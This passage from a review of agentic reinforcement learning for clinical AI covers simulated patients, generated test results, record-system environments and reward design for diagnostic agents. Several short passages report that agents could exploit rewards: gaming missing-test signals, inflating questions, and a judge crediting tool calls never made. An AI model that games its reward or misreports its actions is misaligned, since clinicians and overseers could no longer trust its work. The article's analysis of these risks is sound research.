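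Halving that allowance to 10 cut GPT-4's accuracy on the examination-based cases from 52% to 25%. This drop suggests that answers late in the encounter often affected the diagnosis. Raising the allowance to 30 reduced accuracy slightly, which Schmidgall and colleagues think may be because longer conversations are harder to handle. They also found that a model's score on the original examination questions only weakly predicted its score in the interactive version, so examination results are a poor guide to whether a model can gather evidence.

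### When the evidence is already in the record

Sometimes the necessary information is in the patient's record, but nobody has looked it up. In *Synthetic Hospital*, Park, Chen and Dettmers (2026) tested whether working as an agent helps in that situation. They created 1,268 fictional patients from medical examination questions, each with two to eight encounters, and ran GPT 5.3, Mistral Large and Llama 4 Scout on 100 of them without additional training for the task.

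Each model worked under three conditions. In the first, it received the relevant chart in its prompt and gave one response. In the second, it received the same material but worked as an agent, with 13 record-system tools and up to 40 actions. In the third, the agent received only a patient identifier and had to find the evidence itself. The difference between the first two conditions shows the effect of the agent loop, in which the model repeatedly acts and reads the result.

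When the chart was supplied, the loop lowered the score in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and task. GPT 5.3's score for summarising a chart, for example, fell from 0.342 to 0.196, and fell further to 0.142 when the agent had to retrieve the evidence. Some of the losses came from sessions where the agent never produced a usable answer, which Park and colleagues scored as zero. These sessions took in an average of 145,000 tokens, compared with 60,000 for successful ones. The researchers suggest that a scripted search followed by one response may work better than a general-purpose agent when the evidence is in predictable places.

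The exception was diagnosis across a long record, where the model had to list the main diagnoses from all of a patient's encounters. The measure, severity-weighted F1, runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of listed diagnoses that are correct with the share of correct diagnoses that the model listed, giving more weight to severe conditions. Agents that retrieved their own evidence scored higher than a single response by 0.14 for GPT 5.3 (0.841 against 0.705), 0.14 for Mistral Large and 0.34 for Llama 4 Scout.

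This benefit differs from the value of information in the clinic example, because the single-response models had the relevant chart too. Park and colleagues attribute the benefit to the agent's ability to choose what to read, but copying may also contribute. In these synthetic records, the medical history in each later note begins with a list of diagnoses from earlier visits, so an agent that opens the latest note can copy much of the answer. Llama 4 Scout was the weakest of the three models when it gave a single response and the strongest when it retrieved its own evidence, which is hard to explain by diagnostic skill alone. The experiment supports using agents to search long records, but it is weaker evidence that they reason better about a new illness.

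### Sorting clinical tasks

The three conditions separate common clinical tasks fairly well.

| Task | What is missing at the start | Cost of finding out | What the answer can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | Symptoms, medicines and past illnesses the patient has not mentioned | Time and the patient's patience | The next question and the diagnosis |
| Sequential test ordering | Results of tests not yet done | Money, delay and sometimes risk | The next test and the diagnosis |
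| Triage | Warning signs of an emergency | Delay | How soon, and where, the patient receives care |
| Record retrieval and ordering | Facts spread across many notes | Tool calls and reading capacity | The problem list, or the order the agent places |
| Titration | The patient's response to the present dose | Waiting, monitoring and possible harm | The next dose |
| Chronic care | Changes in the illness between visits | Repeated visits and tests | Treatment, referral and follow-up |
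| Examination questions | Nothing | None | Nothing |
| Summarising a supplied note | Usually nothing | Usually none | Usually nothing |
| Patient-education text | Perhaps the reader's language or reading level | One question | The wording |

Whether a clinical task needs a multi-step policy depends more on its setting than on its name. Triage from a completed form may need only one response, but triage over the telephone requires asking questions. Summarising a note becomes a retrieval task if the agent isn't given the note and must first work out which notes are relevant. Writing patient-education text may justify a question about the reader, but a form can usually collect that detail in advance.

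Developers have used agentic RL mainly for history-taking and test ordering. According to Liévin and colleagues' survey of earlier systems, DoctorAgent-RL and Doctor-R1 learn to question simulated patients in encounters of about 10 turns. DiagAgent learns to order examinations and laboratory tests over at most 12 turns, in a simulator built from hospital records. SALUS also learns to order tests with GRPO, but updates the model step by step. Baichuan-M3 covers questioning, differential diagnosis, testing and final diagnosis, with a separate reward for each stage. Liévin and colleagues' ResidencyRL agent learns from the whole consultation, including triage when the patient needs urgent care.

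Work on the other tasks is at an earlier stage or uses different methods. Murphy and Saenz trained agents with GRPO on their dosing task and on triage of prescription refill requests, but both tasks represent the patient only as a short list of yes-or-no findings. For record retrieval, Park and colleagues tested only existing models, but they released 7,619 automatically scored tasks that developers could use for training. For chronic care, *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (2026) describes a version of AMIE that follows patients over several visits. Its developers fine-tuned it on simulated dialogues, and Liévin and colleagues list its training methods as supervised fine-tuning and RLHF.

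### Treatments that take time to work

For titration and chronic care, the simulator also needs a model of how patients respond to treatment. Asking about a medicine doesn't change the patient's illness, and the answer is already in the hidden case file, but treatment changes the patient's state, sometimes weeks later. To train an agent that raises a dose, waits and then adjusts it, the simulator has to produce plausible blood pressures or laboratory results for doses that the patient in the original case never took.

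Most current environments, including the one that Liévin and colleagues built, lack such a model. Murphy and Saenz draw each patient's findings at the start and keep them fixed, and a dosing episode ends as soon as the agent chooses a dose. The agent can learn how much information to gather before prescribing, but not how to correct a dose that turns out too high. Hospital records are only a partial substitute, because they show what followed the dose a doctor chose but not what would have followed the alternatives.

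The virtual diabetes patients that Frost and colleagues used, described in the background section, are an exception. Their blood glucose responds to insulin, so an agent can learn from the consequences of its doses. A simulator for general practice would need similar models for many illnesses and for drug combinations, and would also have to represent patients who miss doses or don't come back.

### Whether a well-prompted system is enough

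A task that needs a multi-step policy may not need agentic RL, because developers can also get such a policy by prompting an existing model. The best-known evidence for this comes from Nori and colleagues at Microsoft, who built a benchmark, SDBench, from 304 difficult cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The agent starts with two or three sentences about a patient and can ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model called the gatekeeper holds the full case and reveals only the findings the agent specifically requests.

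When a requested test does not appear in the published case, the gatekeeper invents a plausible result, because replying that the result was unavailable would hint that the test was irrelevant. The benchmark measures both diagnostic accuracy and the cost of gathering evidence. Another language model judges the final diagnosis, and software estimates the cost from one US health system's prices, counting each doctor's visit as $300.

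The researchers also built the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), which prompts one model to play a panel of five doctors without changing the model's parameters. One doctor keeps a ranked list of diagnoses, and another chooses tests that would distinguish between them. A third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth looks for cheaper ways to get the same information, and the fifth checks for errors.

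With a minimal prompt, OpenAI's o3 model diagnosed 78.6% of the cases correctly, at an average cost of $7,850. The same model inside MAI-DxO reached 81.9% for $4,735. A version of MAI-DxO that tracked its budget reached 79.9% for about $2,400, and one that combined several panels reached 85.5% for $7,184. Across models from several companies, MAI-DxO raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points.

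The prompts changed the search for information in the case of a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal who had drunk hand sanitiser. With the minimal prompt, o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered expensive tests such as a brain scan, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisons available in the hospital, asked the patient about hand sanitiser before ordering anything, and reached the correct diagnosis for $795.

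These results show that prompting can greatly improve how a capable model gathers evidence. However, the minimal prompt told o3 to order enough tests and did not mention their cost, so adding one sentence about prices might have produced some of the savings. The accuracy gain for o3 with a single panel was not statistically significant, although the reduction in cost was. SDBench contains no healthy patients, so it cannot show how often a system would diagnose a disease in someone who is well. On the 56 most recent cases, 21 doctors averaged 19.9% accuracy, but they were all generalists, and the researchers asked them not to use search engines or other outside sources.

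Newer work also finds large gains from prompting. *MDIA* (2026) reports that a multi-agent pipeline built on Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.617 on HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 clinical cases, while the model alone scored 0.438. A single-agent version scored 0.578, so dividing the work among several agents probably accounts for only a small part of the gain.

None of these comparisons included an agent trained with RL on the same task, so they do not rule out a benefit from such training. *GraphDx* (2026), a later prompted system for sequential diagnosis, uses MAI-DxO as a baseline but leaves out DiagGym, the environment in which DiagAgent learned to order tests. A direct comparison is difficult because DiagGym relies on a predefined list of actions, whereas the agents in the *GraphDx* comparison converse freely. Liévin and colleagues report that their trained agent kept its advantage when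 used within a set of expert-designed prompts, which suggests that training and prompting can complement each other.

General-purpose agents still fail many multi-step healthcare tasks. In *HealthAgentBench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six agents from OpenAI and Anthropic one attempt at each of 75 tasks, such as querying large clinical databases and interpreting very large pathology images. Success rates ranged from 32.0% to 57.3%, with Claude Opus 5.5 the highest. Agentic RL on consultations would not necessarily raise these rates. Tasks involving CT and MRI scans were especially difficult, and reading the images more accurately might help more on those tasks than choosing the next step better.

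## Training environments: simulated patients, patient records and tools

Training an agent on whole encounters requires software that can respond to whatever the agent says or does. In POMDP notation, the software must sample the next state and observation from $P(s_{t+1},o_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$ at every turn.

The software also has to reply quickly and restart each case many times, because GRPO compares several attempts at the same case. The reinforcement learning experiment in *MedAction* uses eight attempts at each of 2,896 cases, with up to eight turns per attempt, so one pass through the cases can require about 185,000 replies.

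The simulated patient should also be equally forthcoming in every attempt. Suppose the woman with swollen lips volunteered the name of her pill in only one of four consultations. That consultation would probably score best, and training would reinforce the questions asked in it even though they hadn't led her to name the pill.

Developers have tried to meet these demands with language models that play patients, test results taken or generated from medical records, and working copies of the software that clinicians use.

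### How ResidencyRL generates its patients

Liévin and colleagues produced most of their roughly 57,000 cases in four stages. Software first generates a random patient, sampling age to match US telehealth use, and ethnicity, first name and city to match US population data. It also draws personality scores. For example, a patient with high neuroticism exaggerates symptoms, and one with low agreeableness challenges the doctor. Another score, from 1 to 5, sets how much effort the patient puts into replies.

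The software then picks one of 81 presenting complaints, which range from cough to travel advice. Each is equally likely, so an animal bite comes up as often as a sore throat. This gives the agent practice with uncommon problems, but it also distorts the base rates that determine whether a question is worth asking or a test worth ordering.

In the second stage, Gemini 3.1 Pro writes the case, including the history, medicines, true diagnosis and ranked alternatives. It draws on links between symptoms and diseases in DDXPlus, a public dataset for automatic diagnosis. A complexity setting controls the difficulty, with level 1 giving an otherwise healthy person a textbook illness. At level 5, the patient has a rare disease that resembles a harmless one, has at least four other conditions, and gives an unreliable history.

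A language-model judge then checks whether the case is consistent, realistic and complete, and accepts, corrects or rejects it. The judge should catch a diagnosis that is impossible at the patient's age, or a medicine the patient should not take. Liévin and colleagues call this judge independent, but it also relies on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it could miss errors that the same model made when writing the case because of gaps in its medical knowledge. The last stage removes cases whose summaries are nearly identical.

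These stages yield 49,870 telehealth cases. The researchers added 5,000 history-taking cases in which the diagnosis depends on one withheld fact, such as a patient's job, recent travel or the exact name of a drug. A patient with a painful tendon may mention "an antibiotic", but the doctor needs to know that it was a fluoroquinolone, a class that can damage tendons. Each file specifies the hidden fact, the question that should reveal it, and the differential diagnosis with and without it. History-taking cases make up about 9% of the files but are oversampled to 15% of the training mixture.

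Another 2,583 cases, 2% of the training mixture, test safety. They include heart attacks with symptoms that the patient plays down, signs of abuse, mental health crises and attempts to manipulate the doctor. In one category, the prompt instructs the patient model to blame an emergency on harmless causes and resist advice to call an ambulance. At the lowest of three difficulty levels, the patient admits the truth after one direct question. At the highest, the patient does so only after several turns of persistent, sympathetic questioning.

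### What the patient reveals, and what the agent can do

At each turn, the patient model receives the case file, the conversation so far and the agent's latest message. Its prompt separates what the patient volunteers, such as the main complaint and any worries, from background that the patient gives only when asked directly. The model also adjusts its vocabulary, so a patient with low health literacy might say "the little white heart pill" instead of "atenolol". Replies should stay under about 50 words, and if the agent asks several questions at once, the patient should answer only the first.

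Before replying, the model checks its draft for eleven known failures, including physiological inconsistency, knowledge that the patient could not have, and excessive cooperation. It does not receive the agent's private reasoning, tool calls or the scoring rubric, so the patient cannot confirm a diagnosis that the agent has considered but not mentioned.

The agent has seven documentation tools. One opens any chart from before the consultation. The others submit the main diagnosis, the ranked alternatives, the urgency, the management plan, a plain-language summary for the patient and a clinical note. A separate command ends the encounter, so the limit of eight tool calls allows one use of each.

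Apart from the chart, these tools only record conclusions. The agent can recommend a blood test in its plan, but it never receives the result. The limit of 60 dialogue turns has little effect, since encounters typically took 16 to 32 turns after 100 training steps.

### The lip-swelling case, compared with its file

The file for the woman with swollen lips includes an instruction to withhold the name of her pill and describes her as a polite, reserved person who tends to give short answers.

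The agent first asks about her breathing and swallowing because airway swelling could kill her. The absence of itching and hives then makes an ordinary allergic reaction less likely. In the message that gets the name lisinopril, the agent also asks how long she has taken the drug.

The agent sends six more messages about other possible causes and her background, including ibuprofen (which can also cause swelling), allergies and recent dental work. It then tells her that it cannot give a final diagnosis and that a provider will join her shortly. Only its submission for the clinician includes the diagnosis of lisinopril-induced angioedema and the instructions to stop the drug and send her to an emergency department.

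The patient model does not consistently follow the rule to answer only the first part of a question. It answers both parts of the question about the drug's name and duration, and several of its other replies break the same rule. Oncologists who later reviewed the trained agent criticised it for asking several questions at once. The agent has little reason to stop doing this when the simulated patient often answers them all.

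When the patient model does follow the rule, the agent may still not get all the information it asks for. The agent asks about allergies and about relatives with unexplained swelling, and the patient mentions only her penicillin allergy. The agent does not ask about her family again, although it later lists hereditary angioedema as a possibility.

The patient model also contradicts its file. When asked about smoking, alcohol and drugs, she replies "No, nothing else", but her file records one or two drinks at weekends. The error is harmless here, but in a case where the diagnosis depended on alcohol use, an agent could ask the right question, receive a false answer and lose reward for missing the diagnosis.

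### Generating test results from hospital records

Hospital records contain results only for the tests that doctors ordered. If an agent orders a scan that the patient never had, the record contains no result for it, and the encounter cannot continue normally. *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with DiagGym, a language model that generates the missing result.

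If $a_{t+1}$ is the test that the agent requests, DiagGym draws the result $e_{t+1}$ from

$$e_{t+1}\sim\Phi_{\text{env}}(\,\cdot\mid a_{t+1},E_t,B).$$

$E_t$ contains the earlier tests and their results, and $B$ is the patient's profile, which includes the final diagnosis. The agent receives $E_t$ and the patient's initial history, but not the diagnosis. It requests tests until it chooses to give a diagnosis.

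The researchers built DiagGym from MIMIC-IV, a large research database of hospital records. They removed patients whose final diagnosis already appeared in their history, because many of them had transferred from elsewhere with the diagnosis already known. They put each remaining patient's physical examination and tests from the day before admission in chronological order. They trained DiagGym on 114,239 records to predict each result from the patient's profile and the earlier results. The average patient had 29 test records, 26 of them from the laboratory.

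To check the generated results, Qiu and colleagues set aside 863 patients, each with a different disease. GPT-4o judged whether each patient's complete set of results was free of contradictions, and three physicians, each with more than ten years' experience, did the same for a random sample of 100. For comparison, the researchers prompted general-purpose and medical models to generate results.

| Source of the results | Consistent according to GPT-4o | Consistent according to at least two of three physicians |
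|---|---|---|
| DiagGym | 96.9% | 95% |
| MedGemma 27B | 89.9% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 88.8% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 92.4% | 44% |

The physicians' ratings strongly support DiagGym. They also show how unreliable a model judge can be for this purpose, because GPT-4o ranked Qwen2.5-72B second and the physicians ranked it last. A developer relying on GPT-4o alone might have concluded that an ordinary prompted model was almost good enough.

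The physicians also rated DiagGym's individual results at 4.49 out of 5 for similarity to the real ones, compared with 4.09 for DeepSeek-v3. DiagGym's numerical results varied slightly less than the real ones, with a normalised variance of 4.65 (with large uncertainty) against 5.31. DiagGym needs about half a second on one GPU to generate each result, while DeepSeek-v3 needs 16 GPUs and about 63 GPU-seconds. For 185,000 results, that is about 27 GPU-hours for DiagGym and more than 3,200 for DeepSeek-v3.

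These checks compare DiagGym's results with those of tests that patients really had. Training depends on DiagGym most when the agent orders a test that the patient did not have, and the checks leave this use largely untested. Doctors order tests for a reason, so the records contain few examples of what an unnecessary scan would have shown.

Because DiagGym is given the diagnosis, its results may also fit the disease too neatly. In an example of appendicitis, the blood count shows raised neutrophils and the CT scan shows a swollen appendix with inflamed fat around it, as in a textbook. Real appendicitis sometimes produces a normal blood count or an unclear scan. A check for contradictions would not detect an excess of typical cases, and an agent trained on them could learn to trust a single test too much. Qiu and colleagues did not measure this bias, but they acknowledge that DiagGym does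 not model the mechanisms of disease and that its data favour emergency and intensive care.

### When a test comes back unavailable

*MedAction* gives the agent only test results documented in published case reports. A language model turns each of 2,896 reports into an opening description and a list of documented tests with their findings. When the agent requests a listed test, it receives the published finding. For any other test, it receives "UNAVAILABLE".

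Agents name tests in their own words, so the reinforcement learning version has to match each name to a test in the report. It first standardises spelling and abbreviations, then tries a list of synonyms. If neither finds a match, a search model finds similar tests in the report and a small language model decides whether any of them is the one the agent meant.

The case reports document only about five tests each, and their authors favoured unusual or decisive findings. Sensible routine tests are therefore often unavailable, and requesting one still uses one of the agent's eight turns. The paper acknowledges this and warns against treating the documented tests as a complete or ideal set.

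Another problem is that the missing results carry information. In the imitation learning version, the reply gives "equipment maintenance or lack of specialized personnel" as the reason, but the prompt includes an instruction to treat an unavailable test as a reason to consider other diagnoses. According to the prompt in the reinforcement learning version, an unavailable test is not part of the case's workup. An agent could learn to request the test that would confirm a suspected disease and drop the suspicion if the test is unavailable. This works in the simulator because a report on that disease would probably have included the test. In a hospital, a test may be unavailable because a scanner is broken, which is not evidence about the patient's diagnosis.

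Nori and colleagues' gatekeeper, described in the previous section, generates plausible but made-up findings to avoid giving such hints, which brings back the risk of false or overly typical results. Developers could also make some documented tests unavailable at random, so that a gap would be weaker evidence about the disease. Agents need some practice with gaps. In *MedAction*, a model trained only on ideal sequences, in which every test returned something useful, tended to get stuck whenever a case departed from that pattern.

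### Code, record systems and screens

Much clinical work takes place in software, where the environment can compute a reply instead of inventing one. *MedAgentGym* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) contains 72,413 tasks that an agent solves by writing code, such as querying a hospital database or calculating a risk score. *HealthCraft* (Dent, 2026) simulates an emergency department whose records follow FHIR, a widely used standard for exchanging health data. *MedUIGym* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides a hospital record system that an agent operates through the screen, as a clinician would.

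| Environment | What the agent sees | What it can do | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedAgentGym | A written problem, data, and the output or errors from its code | Write and run programs, and install software | The output matches a reference answer |
| HealthCraft | Records that its searches return, some of them late or incomplete | Use 24 tools to search, calculate, place orders, change records, and discharge or transfer patients | The actions and messages meet a list of yes-or-no criteria |
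| MedUIGym | Screenshots of a record system | Click, type, scroll and use keyboard shortcuts | The answer, exported table or change to the chart meets the task's requirements |

MedAgentGym runs each task in an isolated container, so faulty code cannot damage the data or affect another task. If a program fails, the software rewrites the error message in plain language, and the agent can correct its code and try again. Some of the original tasks came with a sample program but no answer, so Xu and colleagues ran the program and stored its output as the answer. An agent can therefore succeed with different code that produces the same result. These checks are exact, but the agent never has to get information from a person.

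Dent added some of the flaws of a real record system. Searches return at most ten results without indicating that more exist. Some laboratory results arrive two hours late, some notes contain ambiguous abbreviations, and some abnormal findings are unrelated to the patient's problem. The software generates these flaws from a fixed random seed, so every agent faces the same ones. The tools are more reliable than real software, since they respond immediately and never fail halfway through an order.

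Many of HealthCraft's tasks involve pairs of conditions that look alike but need different treatment. Chest pain, for example, can come from a heart attack or a tear in the aorta, and a blood thinner that helps with a heart attack can be fatal for a patient with a tear. Software checks that the agent did not order a blood thinner by searching a log of every tool call. Other grading criteria use a text search or a language-model judge.

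The log is more reliable than the judge. Dent rechecked 44 of the judge's criteria against the log and found 63 disagreements. In 73% of them, the judge had passed the agent based on tool calls it never made. HealthCraft is so far a test, not a training environment, and Dent warns that agents could exploit its current reward, which the next section describes.

MedUIGym combines 15,739 tasks from 17 earlier collections, including Park and colleagues' synthetic hospital. To order a follow-up scan, an agent might scroll through the chart to find an earlier CT report, open the order form, type the reason, save the order and check that it appears in the record. If the agent issues several actions together, it receives feedback on each action but only one new screenshot, after the last. Every task starts with a fresh copy of the record system, so an order from one attempt cannot affect another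 attempt.

The agent can also work on the same records through database queries or FHIR requests, and its work is scored the same way. This lets Qiao and colleagues separate difficulty with the clinical task from difficulty using the screen. Common errors in the screen-based attempts they examined included opening the wrong record and choosing the wrong control.

### Where simulation breaks down

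Liévin and colleagues argue that earlier simulated patients are often too helpful, since real patients play down symptoms, leave out parts of their history and resist advice. Their own history-taking cases may err in the other direction, because a general question never reveals the hidden fact. Many real patients would mention a new pill when a doctor asks whether anything has changed recently. An agent trained on these cases could learn to undervalue open questions and rely on long lists of specific ones.

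Simulated patients also stay the same while the agent works. ResidencyRL's grader can judge a treatment plan only against the case file, and in DiagGym the agent can only order tests and name a diagnosis. Qiu and colleagues describe a patient with a ruptured ectopic pregnancy and unstable circulation. The agent quickly ordered the right tests and reached the right diagnosis, but it did not start resuscitation or alert a surgical team. In its training environment, her condition would not have worsened during the delay.

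DiagGym's training data also leave out changes in test results over time. When a patient had the same test more than once, the researchers used only the earliest result, to exclude the effects of treatment. But doctors often repeat a test to see how the result has changed. For example, a rising level of troponin, a protein released by damaged heart muscle, helps to identify a heart attack.

ResidencyRL depends heavily on one family of models. Gemini 3.5 Flash plays the patient and is also the agent's starting point, while Gemini 3.1 Pro writes the cases, checks them and grades the encounters. The patient model may understand the agent's phrasing more easily than a person would. If Gemini 3.1 Pro is wrong about a disease, the case, the check and the grade could all contain the same mistake, and training would reward the agent for repeating it. DDXPlus adds some outside medical information,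 but Qiu and colleagues describe its cases as synthetic too. Liévin and colleagues recognise the risk of shared blind spots, but they did not train a second agent with another company's model as the patient, which would have helped to measure that risk.

Ordinary software faults can matter just as much. Dent fixed six bugs in HealthCraft between its second and eighth pilot versions, and over the same period the ranking of the two models under test reversed. In a training environment, such faults would affect what the agent learns as well as its score.

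The main human check on ResidencyRL's simulated patients comes from physicians who compared the trained agent with its starting model and judged 99 of 100 cases realistic for both. These test cases were not used in training, so the ratings do not cover the 57,000 generated cases, including the deceptive patients. Clinicians designed the test cases and held conversations with a Gemini-based patient, and the researchers used those conversations to set each patient's history and behaviour. Physicians can judge from a transcript whether an exchange is plausible, but not how often real patients would withhold the same fact. The researchers excluded three of the 100 cases from the comparison because the simulator produced discrepancies, so a conversation can apparently look realistic even when the simulation has gone wrong.

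## How a clinical encounter is scored

When a simulated consultation ends, the training software reduces the whole record to one or a few numbers. In single-response RLHF, a reward model trained on people's comparisons of answers scores each response. Developers of clinical agents mostly write the scoring rules themselves, combining credit for a correct diagnosis, deductions for questions and tests, marks from a language model that follows a written rubric, and penalties for dangerous acts.

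### A correct diagnosis, minus the price of the tests

The simplest reward compares the final diagnosis with the known one, which requires no grader. In *Language Agents for Hypothesis-Driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) use this reward to train LA-CDM, an agent that orders tests for patients with abdominal symptoms. The cases come from the hospital records of 2,400 patients, each with one of four conditions, such as appendicitis. The agent receives a fixed positive reward for naming the right condition and a fixed negative reward for naming a wrong one.

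On its own, this reward ignores how the agent reached its answer. A lucky guess earns as much as a diagnosis confirmed by ultrasound, and ordering every scan carries no penalty. Bani-Harouni and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for each test, based on the price list of the hospital that supplied the records. They scale the prices so that ordering every test exactly cancels the reward for a correct diagnosis. A CT scan ($1,306) cancels about 13% of that reward, an MRI scan ($4,866) about 49%, and a complete blood count ($71) less than 1%.

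Adding the charge reduced the average cost of tests from $1,428 to $1,296 per patient. Mean accuracy across the four conditions fell from 82.3% to 81.3%. Accuracy on diverticulitis fell further, from 82.1% to 75.0%, but the whole test set had only about 240 patients, so this drop could be due to chance.

When the researchers made the blood count many times more expensive than any other test and retrained the agent, it requested the blood count in 2.5% of cases instead of 19.2%, and its diagnoses became somewhat less accurate. A badly chosen price can therefore teach an agent to skip a useful test.

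### A reward for justified confidence

LA-CDM also learns to say how sure it is. Before each decision, the model names its leading diagnosis and gives a confidence from 0 to 10, which the software converts to a number $c$ between 0 and 1. The reward, before rescaling, is

$$R_{\text{conf}}=\begin{cases}\log c & \text{if the diagnosis is right}\\ \log(1-c) & \text{if it is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

If the diagnosis is right with probability $p$ and the stated confidence is $c$, the average reward is $p\log c+(1-p)\log(1-c)$, which is highest when $c=p$. For a diagnosis with a 60% chance of being right, stating 0.6 gives an average reward of −0.67, while stating 0.9 gives −0.98. Stating 0.9 instead of 0.6 raises the reward by 0.41 when the diagnosis is right but lowers it by 1.39 when it is wrong.

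Accurate confidence estimates help the model decide when to stop testing, because it uses its stated confidence when choosing between another test and a final diagnosis. Training reduced the expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, from 0.069 to 0.037. In a separate comparison, removing the step that produces the provisional diagnosis and its confidence lowered mean accuracy from 82.3% to 78.5%. That step was also trained with supervision to name the right condition, so the comparison doesn't show how much the confidence reward contributed.

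### ResidencyRL's six dimensions and its penalties

A program can compare two diagnoses, but it can't easily tell whether a doctor responded well to a frightened patient or wrote a sensible follow-up plan. For training ResidencyRL, Liévin and colleagues use Gemini 3.1 Pro to grade each finished encounter on 26 scales, grouped into six dimensions. Almost all the scales run from 1 to 5, and the software converts a score $s$ to $(s-1)/4$, so that every dimension has an average $\bar r$ between 0 and 1. The reward is

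$$R=3\left(\tfrac{2}{9}\bar r_{\text{diagnosis}}+\tfrac{3}{9}\bar r_{\text{management}}+\tfrac19\bar r_{\text{intake}}+\tfrac19\bar r_{\text{communication}}+\tfrac19\bar r_{\text{documentation}}+\tfrac19\bar r_{\text{style}}\right)-P,$$

where the penalty $P$ lies between 0 and 3.

Separate grader calls score different groups of criteria. Each call receives the case file, including the true diagnosis, but only the parts of the record it needs. This makes it less likely that a warm manner will raise the score for drug treatment.

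An invented version of the case of the woman with swollen lips shows how the penalty works. The agent learns that she takes lisinopril and correctly diagnoses angioedema, but its plan replaces the drug with enalapril, which belongs to the same class and could make her airway swell.

| Dimension | What the grader assesses | Weight | Invented score (0 to 1) | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Accuracy and ranking of the diagnoses | 2/9 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
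| Management | Urgency, tests, treatment, follow-up, safety and overall quality | 3/9 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Intake | Symptoms, medicines and past illness, social history, exposures | 1/9 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Communication | Rapport, gathering information, response to emotions | 1/9 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Documentation | Nine qualities of the clinical note | 1/9 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Style | Natural questions, no repetition, a proper ending | 1/9 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
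| Total before penalties | | | | 2.50 |
| Contraindicated action | | | | −3.00 |
| Reward | | | | −0.50 |

The penalty alone would lower even a perfect encounter's score from 3 to 0, the lowest score possible without a penalty, so an agent can't make up for a contraindicated action by doing everything else well. In practice, the management score would probably fall as well, because it includes treatment and safety.

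The effect on training is large. In the earlier GRPO example, the best of the four consultations had a reward of 2.5 and an advantage of +1.21. If it had included the enalapril, its reward would have been −0.5 and its advantage about −1.34. The update would have made all of its messages less likely, including the question that revealed the lisinopril.

The agent also loses 2 points for inventing clinical information or for telling the patient the part of the plan meant for the clinician. In the adversarial cases, it loses 3 points for missing a warning sign or assigning too little urgency, and 2 for failing to ask a critical question. It loses 0.5 points for each formatting error. The total penalty is capped at 3, so an agent that has already recommended a contraindicated drug loses no more points if it also invents a history.

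The length penalty is needed because the rest of the reward encourages an agent to ask too many questions. The four intake scales and one of the communication scales give credit for gathering information, and nothing in the graded part penalizes asking a question. Without the length penalty, more questions could raise an agent's score but never lower it. Liévin and colleagues' agent asked about everything at first, although they wanted it to choose questions that would test a suspected diagnosis.

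The penalty rises linearly between 30 and 40 turns, and at 33 turns it is 0.37, already more than the 0.33 points that a perfect intake score adds. Questions carry no penalty below 30 turns, so the scoring discourages very long consultations but doesn't teach the agent to limit its questions in ordinary ones. LA-CDM, by contrast, applies a penalty from the first test.

### Rubrics written for each case

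ResidencyRL applies the same scales to every routine case. The Chinese company Baichuan instead uses a model to generate criteria for each case (*Baichuan-M2*, 2025). Medical experts first defined what to assess, such as diagnostic accuracy, the logic of the questions, and empathy. A language model then proposed criteria for individual cases, and the experts chose the suitable ones and gave each a whole-number weight from −10 to 10. Language models expanded these examples into a larger dataset. The developers used this dataset to train the model that generates criteria, which works quickly enough to use during training.

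On 100 test cases, the generator's criteria were consistent with the experts' choices 92.7% of the time. This is weaker support than it sounds, because GPT-4.1 did the comparing and two criteria counted as consistent if they assessed the same dimension. For example, two criteria about safe treatment could match even if they warned against different drugs.

Dou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Baichuan-M3*, give the formula that turns such criteria into a reward. A model grader decides whether the agent met each criterion $i$, recording $a_i=1$ if it did and $a_i=0$ if not. With weights $w_i$, the reward is

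$$R_{\text{task}}=\frac{\sum_i w_i a_i-\sum_{i:\,w_i<0}w_i}{\sum_i|w_i|}.$$

The second sum shifts the scale so that the reward always lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the criteria for the lip-swelling case are asking for the drug's name (+10), asking about breathing (+6) and recommending another drug of the same class (−8). An agent that asks both questions and doesn't recommend another drug of that class scores 1. If it asks both but does recommend one, it scores 16/24, or 0.67. If it asks nothing and recommends nothing, it still scores 8/24, or 0.33, because it avoided the harmful recommendation.

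Baichuan-M3 also rewards each of its four stages, from inquiry to final diagnosis, separately. A case moves on to the next stage only if the agent's work on the current one reaches a minimum score. This keeps a poor history from spoiling the training of later stages. But it also gives the agent little practice at noticing and repairing a poor history, which it would need to do in a real consultation. Liévin and colleagues also object that no single reward covers the whole encounter, so a question can earn credit at the inquiry stage even if it doesn't contribute to the later diagnosis.

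*DOCTOR-R1* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides the score more simply, into inquiry and decision. A model grader scores each of the agent's messages on eight qualities, including safety, medical accuracy, information gathering and empathy. At the end, the agent receives a separate reward of 1 for a correct diagnosis, 0.5 for a partly correct one (for example, if the true condition is only among the alternatives) and 0 for a wrong one. The quality of the interview therefore affects the agent's total reward whether or not the diagnosis is correct.

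### How much a dangerous act costs

In an ordinary weighted average, many small successes can hide one serious failure. Lai and colleagues give this as the reason for including a veto in Doctor-R1's reward for each message. A message that falls below the safety threshold gets a reward of −1, whatever its other qualities. If it fails on reasoning or medical accuracy, the reward is −0.75.

HealthCraft, the simulated emergency department that Dent built, extends the veto to the whole encounter. The reward for a task is normally the share of its yes-or-no criteria that the agent meets, but it drops to 0 if the agent fails any criterion marked as safety-critical.

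| Design | Effect of a dangerous act | Result in an otherwise good encounter |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor-R1 | The message that contains it scores −1 | Other messages and the diagnosis keep their rewards |
| HealthCraft | The whole encounter scores 0 | Meeting 10 of 11 criteria earns 0 instead of 0.91 |
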